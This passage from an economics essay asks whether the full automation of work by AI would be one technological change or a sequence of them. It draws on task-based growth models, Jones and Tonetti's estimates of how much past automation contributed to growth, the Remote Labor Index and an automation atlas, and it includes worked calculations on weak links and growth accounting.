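Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered another explanation in 2019. They assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one. When looms make cloth cheap, households spend a smaller share of their income on cloth and more on things that still take labour. Automation gives capital more tasks, but capital then earns less from each one. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year, growth in such a model can stay steady for a very long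 time.

All these models describe automation with a single number, the share of tasks that machines perform, and a loom raises that share in the same way as a language model does. They therefore assume, without testing, that automation is one process. Their category of automation includes any machine that does what a worker used to do. This is close to mechanisation, which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar class as a principle rather than a technology.

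Other economists assume that AI is a single break from earlier automation, just as the task models assume that it is a continuation. For example, Trammell and Korinek describe a model by William Nordhaus in which AI changes the elasticity of substitution so that capital becomes a good substitute for labour throughout the economy.

### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a task model to measure how much automation contributed to growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes tasks "weak links", meaning that the scarcest task limits output however much the economy produces of the others.

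Jones and Tonetti's answer to how much automation adds to growth depends on what counts as automation. A firm moves a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. If only the switch counts as automation, automation has added zero to TFP growth. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms add very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but they account for nearly all growth if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

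Jones and Tonetti credit automation with the later improvement:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's income share × (growth of machines' productivity − growth of workers' productivity)

The baseline covers workers getting better at particular tasks and any gains unrelated to machines. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti needed data on how fast tasks had moved to machines. They had none, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and label each one as automated or not in each decade. By these labels, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, and 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks moved to machines each year.

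As machines take tasks over, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Measured labour productivity then rises even if nobody gets better at anything. Jones and Tonetti subtract this effect from the growth of labour productivity, adjusted for labour's income share, which was 2.3 per cent a year:

2.3 − 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = −0.1 per cent a year

TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and with a baseline this low, all of that growth has to come from machines. Capital's income share averaged 0.35, so machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. These figures are limits rather than exact estimates, and they assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

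Jones and Tonetti then calculated that TFP growth would have been 87 per cent lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks after 1950. This is because the improved machines would have worked on tasks that were already cheap.

That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. The loss falls to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, which means that productivity would have declined. If tasks moved to machines at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, machines' productivity would have needed to grow only 0.1 points faster than workers', but Jones and Tonetti give no estimate of the loss for that case. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's part in past growth at "around half".

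The labels also depend on how finely ChatGPT divides the work, because Jones and Tonetti weight every task on the list equally. If machines do nine of ten tasks, the automated share is 90 per cent. If the list splits the tenth task into eleven smaller ones, the share falls to 45 per cent, although nothing in the economy has changed. The historians' list of 24 general-purpose technologies had the same problem.

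The size of the loss also depends on when automation stops. For single industries, Jones and Tonetti stop automation in 1987 instead of 1950, and the loss is 57 per cent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in retail trade and 20 per cent in computers. They explain that a later date leaves less time for losses to build up.

We should expect a large figure from a category this wide. It includes every machine that took over a human task after 1950, from combine harvesters to spreadsheets, so the figure cannot be compared with Crafts's estimates for steam, which cover particular kinds of equipment.

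Jones and Tonetti also project the model forward, with research becoming more automated, so that automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, the model's last weak link disappears around 2060 and income becomes infinite, though nobody expects that to happen in reality.

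### Why the last tasks count for most

Jones and Tonetti use two extreme cases to show how much weak links limit output. If AI did everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth at the lower elasticity. These calculations hold the output of every other task fixed. The gains are much larger if displaced workers move to the tasks that machines can't do.

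Suppose that ten workers do ten equally important tasks, one each, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the ten amounts:

*Y* = 10 ÷ (1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + … + 1/*X*₁₀)

If each worker produces one unit, output is 1. Now let machines supply five of the tasks without limit. Their five terms shrink to zero, and output doubles to 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The five displaced workers then join the other five tasks. Each of these now has two workers and produces two units, so output doubles again, to 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4. For any share *b* of tasks that machines do, the limit is:

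maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − *b*)²

The table gives this limit as a multiple of output before automation. It also shows the limit if workers stay in their old tasks, and the limit if tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as Jones and Tonetti assume.

| Share of tasks automated | Workers stay, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
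| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit from labour | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

These are upper bounds, because real machines need capital, energy and land, and so cannot perform an unlimited amount of any task. An economy that had automated 99 per cent of its tasks would run short of power stations long before its output rose 10,000-fold.

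With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks raises the limit on output fourfold, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent automated. As long as any task still needs workers, whether it is cutting hair or writing contracts, the number of workers limits output. Automating the last task removes that limit.

The historical pattern would not lead to full automation by itself, because a process that removes 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year never removes all of them. Based on ChatGPT's labels, machines would have been doing about four fifths of the tasks in private business by 2023. At the same pace, people would still be doing 1 per cent of them around 2200. Full automation would need machines to take over the remaining tasks faster and faster, or all at once.

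The last step also makes it impossible to divide credit between technologies. Suppose software can do half of all tasks and robots can do the other half. Either one alone raises the limit on output fourfold, while the two together remove it. A historian who counts them as one technology can credit it with the whole change, but a historian who counts them as two can say only that both were necessary, because nobody can assign a percentage of an unlimited gain to either.

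### The case for one change

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues argue in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that AI differs in kind from earlier automation. Their example is the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did calculations for a living. Those people learned other work, which the calculator couldn't do because it lacked the general abilities that let them retrain. An AI system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have such abilities, so it could also do new jobs as they appeared. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, new tasks would no longer bring work back to people.

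Developers already train a single system by a common method and sell it for many kinds of work, so a better method helps with all of them. Earlier machines couldn't do work that took general intelligence, so people kept doing it. A machine with general intelligence would remove this shared obstacle to automating thousands of tasks.

The Remote Labor Index measures how far the automation of work has gone, using 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

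The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score by July 2026, at 15.8 per cent. The next best system scored 8.3 per cent. Some of the rise came from additions to the software around the models, including a second AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction.

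The score probably understates progress on the parts of a project. When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the first systems' failures, they found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the deliverables, missing pieces in 35.7 per cent and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 per cent. One failed step can ruin a project, since a client can't use a good floor plan if the file won't open. A system can therefore improve on most of the steps without raising its score much, then gain quickly once it stops failing at the rest.

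*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that AI improves across many tasks at once. The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well language models performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. If abilities arrived separately, success should have jumped in one narrow group of tasks after another, but they found little sign of this. Improvement was broad, and success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard by 2030.

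So a single change could still be gradual. One technology could slowly take over all kinds of office work in parallel.

Those who expect a sequence can reply that both studies chose their tasks from work that a computer could in principle do. Mertens and colleagues tested only text-based tasks suitable for language models. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, tutoring and other projects that involve talking to the client, and jobs done in a team. Mazeika and colleagues say that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people on the remote work they left out. A perfect score would be even weaker evidence that a system could do physical work such as plumbing.

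Progress on the index is also uneven. The Center for AI Safety reports that models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail at transcribing music or playtesting a video game, tasks that a skilled professional does quickly. A project's length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. If AI had one general ability that rose steadily, we would expect a more regular pattern.

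### The case for several changes

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, look at every kind of machinery and not only AI. They had a language model classify 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries. For each one, the model judged whether current technology could take over a substantial part of the work in that country at an acceptable quality and cost. They call such tasks exposed, and assign each of them to one of five channels:

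- physical execution, such as a robot that picks goods in a warehouse
- rule-based workflow, such as payroll software
- information transformation, such as translating or drafting a document
- planning and control, such as scheduling staff or routing lorries
- inference and scoring, such as detecting defects or judging credit risk

The Atlas records separately whether AI is central to automating a task, because ordinary software and machinery can also do much of this work. Rule-based workflows account for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Physical execution accounts for roughly 5 per cent in low-income countries and 25 per cent in high-income ones.

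On this evidence, automating all work would take several kinds of equipment, made by different industries. A firm automating a warehouse has to buy robots, scanners and conveyors, while a firm automating its accounts buys software. Better accounting software and cheaper robot arms would each help with only one of these tasks.

The timing of automation varies between countries, as the equipment does. The share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of the tasks examined would be exposed under American conditions but are not exposed locally. For example, software can check land titles where the government keeps formal registries, but not where the answer depends on what a local official remembers. So a machine able to do every task could end human work in one country decades before it did so in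 another.

Tasks may also be automated at different times because they require different data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines learn a task from data, and the use of machines generates more data. In this model, how quickly and evenly automation spreads depends on how much the data from one task help with others. This suggests that the automation of legal work, nursing and plumbing would be close to one change if records of legal work made a system better at the other two. It would be a sequence of changes if each occupation needed its own data, even if every system had the same design.

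Leaving aside growth in capital, the model also implies that automation eventually slows, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10 per cent after 20 years, it would take another 180 years to reach 1 per cent.

Supporters of the single-change view have good replies to some of this. Garg and colleagues required every exposed task to have one main channel, so their method was bound to show several kinds of automation. Their separate record of AI's role supports the single-change view, since AI is central to more than 70 per cent of exposed tasks at the high-income end. The classifications are also a language model's judgements of what current technology could do, so they provide little evidence about what later systems might share.

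Full automation of work could still count as one change even if sectors automated at different times and bought different systems. Factories, homes and farms adopted electricity at different times and bought different equipment to use it, and economists still call it one technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova's account of AI as a large technical system similarly allows for many suppliers contributing to one whole.

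Robotics is harder to count as part of the same change. A system that can work out how to repair a boiler still needs hands that can reach behind the boiler and a battery that lasts the day, and progress on these depends on mechanical engineering and materials. Learned models that control robots may narrow the gap, but Garg and colleagues found that AI is less often central to physical execution than to drafting, scoring or planning. For now, automating all work looks like at least two changes, one of which is the automation of work on a screen.

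### What growth accounts would record

Under full automation a person could earn no more for a task than it cost to have a machine do it. As machines became cheaper and more numerous, labour's share of income would shrink towards zero, and capital's share, which is its weight in the accounts, would approach one. Suppose that wages were 5 per cent of national income, and that output and capital per person both grew by 10 per cent a year:

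0.95 × 10 = 9.5 percentage points from capital deepening

10 − 9.5 = 0.5 points from TFP

With a capital share of 0.35, the American average since 1950, growth accounting would attribute 3.5 points of the same growth to capital deepening and leave a residual of 6.5. With a capital share close to one, an economy that grew by building more machines would seem to have had almost no technical progress, although it could not have grown that way without the inventions that let machines replace people.

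The accounts might look very different just before the last task was automated. In the worked example, machines supply their tasks in unlimited amounts, so those tasks have a price of zero and all income goes to the workers who do the remaining tasks. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about a standard model in which labour and capital are poor substitutes. If capital's productivity grows without limit and nothing else changes, labour's share of income rises towards one.

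This has already happened in a mild form with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. A growth accountant could give AI a tiny weight when it did 99 per cent of tasks and nearly all the weight when it did 100 per cent. Real machines are not free, so the jump would be smaller, but it could still be large.

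If an analyst defines the technology in the accounts as "machines that do human work", then under full automation it would account for nearly all growth by definition, leaving almost nothing to compare it with. To make the accounts informative again, the analyst would have to divide the category into chips, robots, software and power supply, and the accounts would then cover several technologies.

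Social saving would not work either. Suppose people could produce a unit of output for £100, machines produce it for £1, and the economy buys 100 units. Fogel's formula gives a saving of £99 × 100 = £9,900, or 99 times the national income of £100. That overstates the saving because nobody would have bought 100 units at the old price, and there would not have been enough workers to make them. As with steam, neither method can show what the economy would have lost without the machines.

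### Explosive growth and the last bottleneck

Economists who expect explosive growth and those who doubt it disagree partly about this last step. Trammell and Korinek cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that growth will become at least ten times faster if artificial general intelligence arrives this century. Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence as AI that does all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled person. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital reproduce itself with little labour and improve itself through research.

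Unless machines also became more productive, full automation would bring faster growth but not an explosion. In the simplest model Trammell and Korinek describe, an economy that needs no labour grows at its saving rate times the yearly output of each unit of capital, minus depreciation. If people save 25 per cent of output and £1 of machines produces 33p a year, capital grows by about 8 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent after 5 per cent wears out. For growth of 25 per cent a year at the same saving rate, £1 of machines would have to produce £1.20 a year. Whether machines could become that productive depends on research, which is also a chain of tasks.

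Sceptics think that some links in these chains will remain unautomated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only when the vast majority of weak links have been automated, so the large gains will come late. His paper with Tonetti names some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In their model, if 5 per cent of tasks always need people, long-run growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

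Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to these bottlenecks. But someone can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in their fastest scenario, mostly because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner.

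The two sides therefore disagree about whether the remaining tasks will be automated at about the same time. If one general system can learn any job, AI might be able to comfort patients and rewire buildings soon after it can do office work, and labour would stop being a limit within a few years. If each task needs its own inventions, full automation has to wait for the slowest of them, even if AI can do everything else by 2040.

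A sequence could still bring very fast growth before it ended. Suppose that people keep 5 per cent of tasks, such as those of kindergarten teachers and electricians, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. If everyone stays in their present job, unlimited machines in the other tasks raise output to at most 3.6 times its original level. If displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, the limit is 72 times. Reaching that limit over fifty years would mean growth of about 9 per cent a year, several times the American average.
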